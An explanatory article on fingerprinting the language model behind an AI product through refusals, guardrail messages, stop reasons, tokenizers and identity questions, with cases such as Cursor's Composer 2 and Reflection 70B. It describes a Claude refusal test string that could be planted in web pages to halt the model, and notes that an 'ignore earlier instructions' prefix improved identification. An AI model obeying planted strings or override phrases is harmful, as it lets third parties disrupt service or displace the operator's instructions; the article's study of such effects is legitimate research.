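# Identifying the AI Model Behind a Product from Its Refusals

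## What a user of an AI product can and cannot see

Many AI products run on a language model that the company selling the product did not train. A bank's help desk, a tutoring app or a shop's chat window may pass each question to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another developer and show the reply under its own brand, often without naming the model. Researchers have found ways to identify the model from the outside. Refusals are among the more useful clues, because models differ in which requests they decline and how they word their refusals. A tester can send a product a fixed set of awkward questions, note how often it declines and in what words, and compare this refusal profile with those of known models.

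The vendor is the company that trained the model, and the product maker is the company that sells the product to users. One company can be both, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. Often a third company, the host, runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it, as Amazon and Microsoft do.

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gives several reasons why product makers don't name the model they use: they can upgrade it freely, they have more room to customise the service, and attackers who know a particular model's weaknesses are less able to exploit them. But without the name, a customer cannot easily judge what the model is good at or whether the price is fair, and a vendor may not notice that somebody is selling a model whose licence forbids commercial use.

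### One question on its way through a product

In an invented example, a furniture shop called Oakline has a chat assistant on its website, and a customer asks it, "Can I mix bleach into paint stripper to get the varnish off my table?"

The question first reaches Oakline's own application, which Oakline fully controls and which can reject the question before any language model processes it. Some services check what a message is about (intent detection) and return a stock reply if it is off-topic. Li and colleagues warn that a tester who puts coding questions to a medical assistant may get such a reply. The application can also add material to the question, such as the customer's order history or pages from a web search, and later filters check that material too. Anthropic, the vendor of the Claude models, tells users of its apps that its checks cover files, memory and search results, so text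 the user never typed can trigger them.

Next the application puts Oakline's system prompt in front of the question. These are hidden instructions, perhaps "Help customers choose and care for furniture. Politely decline anything else." The model words any refusal that follows, but the rule is Oakline's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, has a close parallel: when a user asks a recipe app's assistant for sports news, the assistant should reply that it deals in recipes and offer help with cooking. Most current models would probably do much the same under the same instruction, so from a refusal like this a tester learns more about Oakline than about the model. (The terms can confuse. OpenAI calls the product maker's hidden text a "developer message" and keeps "system message" for text that OpenAI itself adds, which product makers may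 not know about. Even Oakline may not see everything that shapes its assistant's answers.)

An input filter then checks the question. A filter that is separate from the model and can block questions or answers is called a guardrail. The host or the vendor usually runs it, and the product maker can often adjust it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that when a guardrail on Amazon's hosting service blocks a question, the customer receives a preconfigured message and nothing the model might have written. Product makers can write that message themselves, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The refusal a customer sees may therefore have been written months earlier by an Oakline employee rather than by the model.

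Infor, a maker of business software, includes a sample response in its help page *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*. The reply text is "Blocked due to policy violation", and a field beside it lists the model as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The token counters, which record how much text the model took in and produced, are at zero, so Claude had no part in the wording. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when Microsoft's filter blocks a question, the application receives an error code instead of an answer, and its developers decide what the customer reads.

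After the filter, a router chooses which model gets the question. Oakline might write one that sends short questions to a cheaper model. A vendor's filter can also cause a switch. Several recent Claude models come with classifiers that decline certain requests, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows product makers how to have another Claude model answer instead. Fallback routing means sending some requests to a model other than the one the user selected. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically, but product makers who use its API, the interface through which software calls a model, have to turn it on. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in the apps, while the same flag produced an outright refusal through the API.

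If the question gets this far, the model may explain why the mixture is dangerous or decline to answer. The vendor controls this step through training, so a refusal here reflects that training more directly than other kinds of refusal do.

An output filter, again the host's or the vendor's, checks what the model wrote. Amazon's filter can replace the whole answer with the preset message or mask only the sensitive parts. If the application shows the answer as the model produces it, Microsoft's filter can cut it off partway through. Oakline's application handles the result last. It can remove the field that names the model and replace an error code with "Sorry, something went wrong," so that the customer sees only that message and not the earlier steps.

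### Why models refuse differently

Vendors set different rules for their models. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their vendors' published rules, contrasts Anthropic, which trains its models against a "constitution" of principles, with OpenAI, which maintains a long, detailed specification. Detailed rules specify which requests a model should refuse. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, a model should write a candidate's persuasive speech for a general audience but decline to write a letter that plays on one neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. A model from a vendor with no such rule might write both, so making both requests could help to tell the two vendors' models apart.

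OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither product makers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. If the model follows the document, no system prompt from Oakline should get it to give a recipe for methamphetamine, but one could easily change the assistant's tone or its willingness to insult a customer who asks to be insulted. Questions covered by the hard rules should therefore make more consistent tests.

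Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) similarly argue that refusals of harmful requests are a stable signal, because models refuse such requests whatever the system prompt. Their program, *LLMmap*, identifies a model from a few answers. They simulated applications that varied in system prompt, randomness settings and the way software wrapped the question. They did not vary filters, so their argument covers Oakline only when the question reaches the model.

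Training teaches a model to follow the rules, but imperfectly. After its first round of training, a language model will continue any text. Vendors then train it further on conversations, and it learns to decline some requests. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the observation that refusals correspond to a consistent direction in a model's internal activations, and that this direction stays stable in models made from the same source but differs between independently trained families. Oakline's customers cannot measure this direction because they do not have the weights, but the finding gives a reason to expect that outward refusals also differ by family.

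A model's behaviour only loosely matches its vendor's policy. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from its own policy document: training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation, and a model may generalise from it in ways nobody intended. Two versions trained under the same policy can therefore refuse differently, which helps testers tell them apart but also means that nobody can work out a model's refusal profile by reading its vendor's policy.

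The wording of a refusal comes partly from example answers. OpenAI's document pairs good and bad replies to hard questions, and OpenAI says the pairs also demonstrate the style it wants. When a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, the good reply declines in one sentence and then offers to explain general engineering steps from safe fields. When a user asks how to multiply a dangerous pathogen, the good reply is only "Sorry, I can't help with that." Wording also differs between vendors. Pasquini and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, tends to restate the harmful task while refusing it, but a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o does not.

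OpenAI allows rules to vary with the user's age, and it promises to be open with users when it changes a model's behaviour significantly because of local laws. The same model may therefore refuse a question from one country or account and answer it from another. A tester should record the location and account used for each question.

### Four tasks that people confuse

Oakline's customers have black-box access to the model, meaning they can send questions and read answers but cannot inspect the weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) contrasts this with white-box access, where an auditor has the model's architecture and parameters. It reports that black-box methods are less reliable because a model's outputs vary while its parameters stay fixed. Customers see only what the chat window displays. Oakline's developers also have black-box access, but they call the model through an endpoint,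 the network address that takes requests and returns answers. Along with the text, they may receive error codes, a stated reason for stopping and a model name.

What anyone can do with that access depends on the question they want to settle.

A security researcher who knows nothing about Oakline's supplier needs answers from many candidate models to compare with the assistant's. Even then, the comparison may not identify the model.

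Oakline itself may want to check an advertised model if it buys access from a reseller that promises a particular vendor's model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that clients of resellers and aggregators have no technical means of confirming which model answers. Because Oakline knows which model was advertised, it can put the same questions to the reseller and to the vendor's own endpoint and check whether one model could have produced both sets of answers. A negative result does not reveal which model the reseller is running instead.

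A developer that has published a model's weights might suspect that Oakline's assistant is an altered copy of that model. Checking this is called provenance testing, which *Stemma* (2026) defines as assessing whether a suspect model belongs to the same lineage as a source. Because an altered copy should count as a match, the test has to use traits that survive further training. An altered copy should fail the check Oakline runs on its reseller, though.

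A consumer group puts fifty questions to the assistant in March, repeats them in June and finds more refusals. The group can detect this change from its own records, without knowing which models the product might use. Finding the cause is harder. A rise in refusals does not by itself mean a new model, because Oakline may have rewritten the system prompt or the host may have altered a filter. AWS, for example, periodically updates the models that power its filters, and the updates apply without any action by the customer.

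A method that does well on one identification task may not do well on another. *One Token Is Enough* tested a single method on 165 models. When checking a claimed identity, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one setting it accepted 7.3% of false claims and rejected 7.3% of true ones. When assigning models to their documented families, it was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but treating 7.3% as the error rate for placing an unknown model would greatly overstate the method's accuracy at that task.

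Naming a model also depends on the list of candidates. In closed-set identification, the program always returns a name from its list. If Oakline moved last week to a model that nobody has added yet, that name will be wrong. Open-set identification can also report that the model is not on the list. Pasquini and colleagues use "open-set" slightly differently. Their second method reduces a model's answers to a row of numbers and looks for the nearest match in a database. They call it open-set because a tester can add new models to the database without retraining the program. Recognising that a model has no entry is a further step. They expect closed-set methods to be more accurate in general, since the program has trained on the models it must recognise. An outsider testing Oakline's assistant rarely knows that the true model is on the list, so a closed-set score will usually overstate the method's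 accuracy in such a test.

### The comparison with operating systems

Computer security has an older version of this problem. *Remote OS detection via TCP/IP Stack FingerPrinting* (Fyodor, 1998) describes how to identify a distant computer's operating system from its replies to network packets. The current version of Fyodor's program, Nmap, sends up to 16 probes, some with combinations of settings that ordinary software would have no reason to send. It then compares the replies with more than 2,600 known fingerprints, according to Nmap's *OS Detection*. The technique works because the standards for network traffic leave gaps. For example, no standard fixes the order in which a reply must list certain options, so programmers at different companies chose different orders.

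Pasquini and colleagues apply the idea to language models. A probe is a question that the tester sends only to identify the model, and a fingerprint is any measured pattern that distinguishes one model from others. Harmful requests correspond to malformed packets, and the refusals they draw correspond to the "error messages".

The first difference between identifying a language model and identifying an operating system is randomness. An operating system generally gives the same reply to the same packet, so a program can identify the system by looking up the reply. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so asking the same question three times can bring a curt refusal, a polite one and a partial answer. Because one answer is weak evidence, a tester has to repeat questions and compare how often each kind of reply appears.

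Customisation is the other difference, and probably the more troublesome one. Oakline can change how its assistant declines a request with one sentence in the system prompt, and it will often do so for reasons unrelated to hiding the model. Operating systems can be disguised too, but this takes a special tool and few administrators bother. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Performing deception to OS Fingerprint* shows how to make a Linux machine look like Windows 8.1 to Nmap. Other difficulties have close counterparts in operating system fingerprinting. Nmap can misidentify a machine when a firewall drops its probes, much as a guardrail can keep a question from reaching the model. According to Nmap's documentation, versions of one operating system are also harder to tell apart than different systems.

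Some of a model's habits survive randomness and customisation. Li and colleagues gave four small open models, two from Meta's Llama series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series, the same system prompt and put five questions to each under ten randomness settings. They then calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer. Each model generally gave its own answers the highest probability, even compared with those from the other model in its series. But a single system prompt is a mild test compared with the layers a product like Oakline's would add.

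## Checking what the product gives away without special tests

Before choosing any test questions, a tester can look for places where the product names its model or nearly does. These checks take minutes, and most don't require candidate models for comparison. Clues from the software around the model are usually stronger evidence than text the model writes, because the software usually has to be accurate for the product to work, while a model can easily write something false about itself.

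### Model names in network traffic

An application's request to a model host normally includes the name of the requested model, so anyone who can read the request can see the name. Oakline's customers probably can't, because Oakline's server sends the request. Software installed on a user's computer is easier to inspect because the user controls the machine.

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* notes that the launch post called the model "frontier-level" and did not mention that Cursor had started from another company's model. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and records what passes. One outgoing request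 contained this identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere is the company behind Cursor. "kimi-k2p5" fits Kimi K2.5, with "p" standing for the decimal point. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published that model's weights. "rl" is presumably reinforcement learning (training by reward), and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. "fast" probably refers to the faster variant, which Cursor shipped as the default, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

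Whoever deploys a model can give it any identifier they like. This one was credible because Cursor had no obvious reason to invent a link to Kimi and the exposure looked accidental. Fynn said that Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5. Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so a tester trying the same check a little later would have found nothing.

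Some accounts also reported that Composer 2 splits text into tokens the same way Kimi does. That would be useful independent evidence, but neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder describes such a test. The Decoder credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model but doesn't explain what they did.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the Kimi connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a congratulatory post reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation and that Cursor used it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate models' coding knowledge and how well they predicted Cursor's own code and tracked state.

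The identifier was less informative about how far Cursor had changed the model. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", but Cursor had also continued Kimi's pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset before applying reinforcement learning. Robinson put the base model's contribution at about a quarter. VentureBeat reports this as a quarter of the total compute, with Cursor's own training making up the rest, while The Decoder reports it as a quarter of the pretraining. If The Decoder is right, the base model's share of the total would be less than a quarter, because the total also includes reinforcement learning.

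On either reading, Composer 2 is a derivative model, meaning one made by changing another model's weights, and its refusals may differ from Kimi's. Nobody needed a refusal to identify the base, and with that much retraining a refusal test might well have been less convincing than the identifier. The answer also stayed useful for longer than the leak did: *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi weights. (VentureBeat also raises the possibility that Cursor had not met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.)

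### Error codes and stop reasons

A tester who can see a model's raw responses, as Oakline's developers can, should check the stop reason, a short code for why the response ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven codes for Claude, including "end_turn" for a normal finish, "pause_turn" for an interrupted series of tool calls, and "refusal". Codes like "pause_turn" belong to Anthropic's format, so finding one in a product's traffic suggests Claude. Finding "model_context_window_exceeded" is also a hint that the model is Claude 4.5 or later, because those models can return it by default, while the product maker has to switch it on for earlier ones.

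Refusals reach the application in different forms. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a safety classifier stops an answer, the API sends a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". Input that fails a validation check produces an error code in the 400 range. If the model itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text. A tester who logs only errors will miss most refusals, including all those Claude writes itself.

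Classifier refusals can also include a category. Anthropic currently uses five: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm", "reasoning_extraction" and "general_harms". The "frontier_llm" label is more distinctive than "refusal", which any company might use. It covers requests that could help someone build a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The same responses have a field naming the model that produced the answer, so a product maker that forwards them unedited reveals which model the product uses.

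These fields are good evidence of which model is running unless someone has tried to hide it, since an intermediary can copy Anthropic's format and put any name in the model field.

### The test string that made Claude refuse

For a while there was an even quicker check for Claude. Developers who build on Claude need to make sure that their software still works properly when a classifier cuts off an answer, perhaps mid-sentence and with no explanation for the user. Testing this with a dangerous request would be awkward and unreliable, so Anthropic published a test string in its documentation that triggered a refusal every time a developer sent it as a prompt. The string was a long run of capitals and digits beginning with the company's name.

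Security researcher Nick Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that a string only one vendor's models react to also shows that a product runs on that vendor's model. A tester could have pasted the Claude string into Oakline's chat window. If the product ran on Claude, the model would have stopped, and the tester would have seen an empty reply, an error or whatever message Oakline had prepared for refusals. Another company's model would have treated the string as odd text and perhaps asked what the tester meant. A harmless string of similar length would have been a sensible control, in case Oakline's application rejected any long run of capitals.

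A positive result meant that Claude was reading the customer's text somewhere in the product. It did not show which version of Claude was running, or even that Claude wrote the answers, since Oakline might have used it only to sort incoming messages. A negative result was weaker evidence, because a product might filter the string out before it reached the model. Frichette advised product makers to do this, since anyone who could put the string in a document or web page that Claude would read could stop Claude from working. Claude would also keep refusing until the application removed the string from the conversation history, so a tester had to start a new conversation before doing anything else.

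The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, put the string on every page of a personal site. When asked about one of the pages, Claude's own app stopped and displayed a notice that began "Chat paused. Sonnet 4.5's safety filters flagged this chat". The notice revealed the exact version, which the string alone could not. But in Aphyr's tests, Claude reacted to the string only when the page marked it as computer code, not when it appeared in ordinary paragraphs. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page from before the string was added.

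Anthropic had removed the string from its *Streaming refusals* documentation by the middle of May 2026, and the late November 2026 version doesn't mention it either. Frichette reports that Anthropic had also changed the behaviour by May 2026, and that the string no longer triggers a refusal. Older guides that recommend it are out of date. A product that answers normally after receiving the string today could be running Claude or any other model.

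### Stock refusal sentences

A filter's standard message can name the vendor. An example response in AWS's documentation for Claude Fable 5 contains the phrase "was blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy". If Oakline showed that message to customers, they would have a strong reason to think the product used Claude. But Anthropic's example for the same category reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm" and names no company. Anthropic also warns developers that the wording is not stable and that their software should not depend on it. A list of exact messages would therefore need regular updating, and the lack of a match would not rule out Claude.

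When the model wrote the refusal itself, a company's name in it is much weaker evidence. In December 2023 a user of Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted a screenshot in which Grok declined a request by citing "OpenAI's use case policy", The Hindu reported. Some people took this to mean that xAI had copied OpenAI's work. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally included some in Grok's training data. He called the problem very rare and said xAI had used no OpenAI code, though the Daily Dot noted that many people remained sceptical.

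Babuschkin's explanation is plausible, because a model trained on many refusals that mention OpenAI will sometimes mention OpenAI when it refuses. But a product that secretly passed its questions to ChatGPT could have produced the same sentence. If xAI did train Grok, the screenshot was good evidence that the training text included OpenAI-related material, but it could not show whether xAI had trained Grok. To determine that, a tester would want many refusals from both Grok and ChatGPT, or some trait that a model does not pick up from training on another model's answers.

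### How a model splits text into tokens

Tokenization is one such trait. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, which the vendor chooses before training the model. Different tokenizers usually split the same paragraph into different numbers of tokens, and training a model on another model's answers does not change its tokenizer.

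Token counts for the same text can differ widely, even between models from one vendor. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Sonnet 5's new tokenizer produces about 30% more tokens from the same text than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did.

A tester who can see the token counters can measure this even if the system prompt is hidden. Each request's count includes the system prompt, but subtracting one request's count from another's removes it. Suppose a short question to Oakline's assistant uses 1,200 input tokens, and the same question with a test paragraph added uses 1,330, so the paragraph accounts for 130. If that paragraph is known to be 100 tokens long under Sonnet 4.6's tokenizer, the assistant isn't running Sonnet 4.6, though it could be running Sonnet 5. This assumes that Oakline sends the text on unchanged and that nobody has altered the counters. Two tokenizers can also produce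 the same count for one paragraph by coincidence, so it is better to try several paragraphs, including some in other languages or in code.

Some services let the user limit the length of an answer but don't show token counts. On these services, the tester can set the limit to ten tokens, ask the model to repeat a known passage, and see where the text breaks off. The cutoff point will often differ between tokenizers.

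An ordinary chat window has no counters or limits. For that case, Pasquini and colleagues mention glitch tokens as one possibility. These are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in a model's training data and that the model may handle strangely. They give the example of asking a model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a word that caused trouble for old ChatGPT models. They did not build the idea into LLMmap, and they are unsure how robust it is.

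A clear mismatch is strong evidence against a candidate, because replacing a finished model's tokenizer generally requires a lot of retraining. A match is weaker evidence for a candidate, because related models often share a tokenizer and derivative models usually keep the one they started with. If Composer 2's tokenizer matched Kimi's, that would point to the Kimi family but wouldn't show how much training Cursor had added.

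### Asking the model who made it

The easiest check is to ask the product which model it uses, but this is probably also the least reliable. Pasquini and colleagues compare it to banner grabbing, which means connecting to a server and reading the software name and version it sends back. Programmers write that information into the server's code, whereas a language model has no such built-in record, so its answer is whatever its training and system prompt make likely.

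Few of the models that Pasquini and colleagues tested knew their own name or origin, and most of those knew only the family. A single one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Others confidently named the wrong model or company. The researchers list 14 such models, including these:

| Model | Actual maker | What it claimed to be, or who it said made it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
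| Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute | OpenAI |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Google | Jasper or GPT-3 |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba | DeepMind |
| DeciLM-7B | Deci | MOSS or FudanNLP Lab |
| Aya-23-8B | Cohere | Coral, another Cohere model |

Eight of the 14 named OpenAI or one of its models in at least some answers, so "I am ChatGPT" is an especially poor clue. Pasquini and colleagues think the usual cause is training on other models' outputs, mostly OpenAI's, which is called distillation when a developer does it on purpose. The list is a set of examples from 2023 and 2024, not a measured error rate, so it can't be used to estimate how often models misname themselves in 2026.

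The system prompt is another source of error. If Oakline writes "You are Oakley, an assistant made by Oakline", the model will probably give that as its identity, but Oakline could just as easily write "You are GPT-4". It is therefore hard to tell whether the model's answer is correct without other evidence.

Wrong answers can still help identify a model if the tester compares them with other models' usual answers instead of believing them. Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly answered Phi, so the mistake distinguishes these closely related models. Google's Gemma models sometimes refused to answer because doing so might "compromise my internal architecture or development process", wording that no other model used. Of the identity questions Pasquini and colleagues tried, "Who created you?" worked best, because system prompts affected its answers less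 than answers to "What's your name?" Starting the question with an instruction to ignore earlier instructions raised identification accuracy by 4%. Questions about the model's training, such as when its data ends, also helped. The answers were often invented, but they tended to differ from model to model.

### The disputed Reflection 70B endpoint

In September 2024, nearly all of these signs appeared in one case, and people still disagreed about what they meant. Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced a model called Reflection 70B. He described it as a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the world's best open-source model (VentureBeat, 2024). Outside testers downloaded the weights and could not reproduce the advertised scores. Shumer then gave some people access to a private endpoint. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured better results there but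 could not confirm which model it had been given (The Decoder, 2024).

Users soon suspected that the endpoint was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a discussion started by the user gileneo on Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, one comment lists the evidence: tokenisation, the handling of a "META" tag, a system message users had extracted, answers in which the model seemed to be Claude, and a filter that apparently removed the word "Claude". In a university lecture on language model forensics, Finlayson (2026) shows a post from the time that makes the same accusation about the filter.

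The answers about Claude were weak evidence by themselves, since a Llama model trained on text from Claude might give them too. A filter on the word "Claude", if there was one, would show that the system tended to produce the word and that somebody wanted it hidden. That could be true of a disguised Claude, but also of a Llama model that embarrassed its developer by calling itself Claude. Tokenisation was the best sign, because further training on Claude's answers would not have changed Llama's tokeniser. Much of this evidence circulated as screenshots, and the endpoint changed over time. DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* (2024) says that later tests reportedly got outputs from Llama and GPT-4o, so anyone who tried to check the evidence a few days later may have been testing a different model.

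The argument on Hugging Face also became confused because people were testing different things. In another thread that gileneo (2024) started, one participant ran the downloaded weights, saw none of the suspicious behaviour, and took this as a rebuttal. Others answered that the accusation was about the hosted endpoint. If the weights behaved differently from the endpoint, that was, if anything, a reason to think the endpoint was running another model.

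About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary published an account. His company, Glaive, had supplied training data and run the endpoint. According to VentureBeat, he said he could reproduce some of the strange behaviour, but denied that the service had used Claude or filtered any words. He also released weights, training data and code so that others could check. A Reddit user objected that a month was long enough to train a new model that would call itself Claude. Another user searched the training data and found many copies of the phrase "as an AI language model", which suggested that some of the data came from ChatGPT. This finding makes accidental imitation more believable in general, but it doesn't explain why the model would name Claude.

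If the tokenisation screenshots were genuine, a relay to Claude explains them better than contaminated training data does. The weights Chaudhary released in October could not disprove a relay, because they do not show what the server was running in September. The server's logs might have disproved it, as might raw responses, with times and token counts, that several people had saved while the endpoint was still behaving oddly.

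## Choosing questions that models refuse differently, and scoring the answers

When a product leaks nothing useful, the tester has to ask it questions and compare its answers with those of known models. Many obvious questions don't help identify the model. Nearly every large vendor's model declines to explain how to build a bomb, so a refusal from Oakline's assistant would rule out very little. Other questions distinguish models well in a laboratory but fail on a real product because its system prompt changes the answers.

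### Two requirements for a probe

Pasquini and colleagues express these two problems as formulas. Let $LLM_v(q)$ be the answer that model version $v$ gives to question $q$, and let $d$ measure how far apart two answers are. A good probe has high inter-model discrepancy:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,d(LLM_v(q),\, LLM_{v'}(q))\,\big]$$

Here, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of candidate versions. The formula selects the question whose answers differ most between versions.

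A good probe also has high intra-model consistency. The version now stays fixed, while $s$ and $s'$ are two ways of setting it up, with different system prompts, randomness settings or surrounding software:

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\,d(s(LLM_v(q)),\, s'(LLM_v(q)))\,\big]$$

This picks the question whose answers change least when the setup changes.

A question can score perfectly on one formula and still be useless, because the gap between models has to be large compared with the variation within one model. "What is two plus two?" gets the same answer under almost any system prompt, but every model gives that answer. A request for a poem gets different text from each model, and also from the same model on each try. For refusals, the simplest choice of $d$ is the difference in refusal rates. If one model refuses a question 80% of the time and another 20%, they are 60 points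 apart, but that gap doesn't help if Oakline's system prompt can move either rate by 60 points.

For LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 promising questions and used a simple search, rather than solving the formulas directly, to find eight that worked well together. They also found that a question can be useful even if it tells most models apart poorly. A string of random characters, for example, helps if a few models respond to it in an unusual way that the other questions don't reveal.

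### Harmful, borderline and harmless requests

Plainly harmful requests should get consistent answers, since models tend to refuse them whatever the system prompt. Pasquini and colleagues found that adding "ignore previous instructions" made little difference to the answers either. But vendors mostly agree about these requests, so borderline requests ought to separate vendors better, because vendors differ in how much risk they accept.

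Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, provide a good test of this. They put 141 protein-design questions to 19 models, five times each. The questions come in sets of three that describe the same task but change the protein. One is an ordinary human protein, one comes from a dangerous pathogen (the borderline case), and one is a toxin or comes from a tightly controlled organism (dual-use, meaning that the work could serve research or harm). A separate set of 15 requests is plainly harmful. These are the refusal rates, in percent, for ten of the models:

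| Model | Human protein | Borderline | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 48.0 |
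| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

For the six strictest models, the claim holds. Plainly harmful requests barely separate them, while their borderline rates run from 2.6% to 97%. Harmless requests are also useful, since GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 look alike on borderline proteins but not on human ones. For the permissive models the claim is wrong. GLM-5, Qwen3 Next and DeepSeek V3.2 are almost identical on borderline requests, and only the plainly harmful ones pull them apart. A tester who doesn't know which kind of model is behind a product therefore needs both kinds of question. (Nothing in the table separates DeepSeek V3.2 from Mistral Large 3.)

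Overall refusal rates also hide differences between topics, so it is better to compare models question by question. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the requests for analysis code but only 57% of the requests to predict a protein's structure. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused about 47% of the coding requests and at least 70% of the requests in most design tasks.

Refusals can reveal a new version if the vendor has changed what it blocks. Weidener and colleagues compared 703 matched answers from successive Claude versions. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on only six, three in each direction, so these questions cannot distinguish the two. Opus 4.7 refused 112 times where Opus 4.6 had answered, and the reverse happened once. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports a later and larger change, in which Fable 5 refused nearly all of a diagnostic test called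 RareBench while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none of it. A tester therefore cannot assume that every Claude version refuses medical questions. Many of these Claude refusals also came from a filter and not from the model's own text, so they are evidence about Anthropic's service more than about the model's weights.

### Repeats and fresh conversations

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much refusals vary by chance. Larsen gave four small open models 876 harmful requests each, under 20 combinations of temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict changed between refusal, partial help and full help for 18% to 28% of requests. Verdicts were somewhat more stable for requests with obvious danger words, though the correlation was weak. Topic made more difference. By Larsen's measure, 89% of copyright requests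 were unstable, while no self-harm requests were. This supports the idea that clearly harmful requests get stable refusals, at least when only temperature and seed change. Larsen did not vary the system prompt.

An unstable question can still be a good probe. If one model refuses it half the time and another never does, enough repeats will show the difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the model's usual verdict 92.5% of the time when temperatures varied, and Larsen recommends ten samples in that situation. An outsider rarely knows a product's temperature, so ten repeats is a sensible minimum.

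Each repeat should start a new conversation. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models 60 questions, each requesting a negative opinion about a type of institution. When an ordinary factual question on the same topic came first, every model answered the opinion question less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. A tester who asks a list of probes in one chat is therefore partly measuring the effect of the earlier questions.

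Without that earlier question, the answer rates ranged from 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 58.8% for GPT-5.6 sol, so opinion questions of this kind separate current models well. Jordan kept only questions that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, and a random selection might show less spread. Older public test sets of harmless requests that look dangerous are now of little use, because the mid-2026 models Jordan tried answered nearly all of them.

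### Political questions as a marker

Chinese regulations require companies to restrict political content in their models, so Chinese politics is an obvious subject for probes. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They asked every question once in each of 100 conversations, in random order.

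When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution does not explain it. Asking in English lowered the refusal rates, but by less than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

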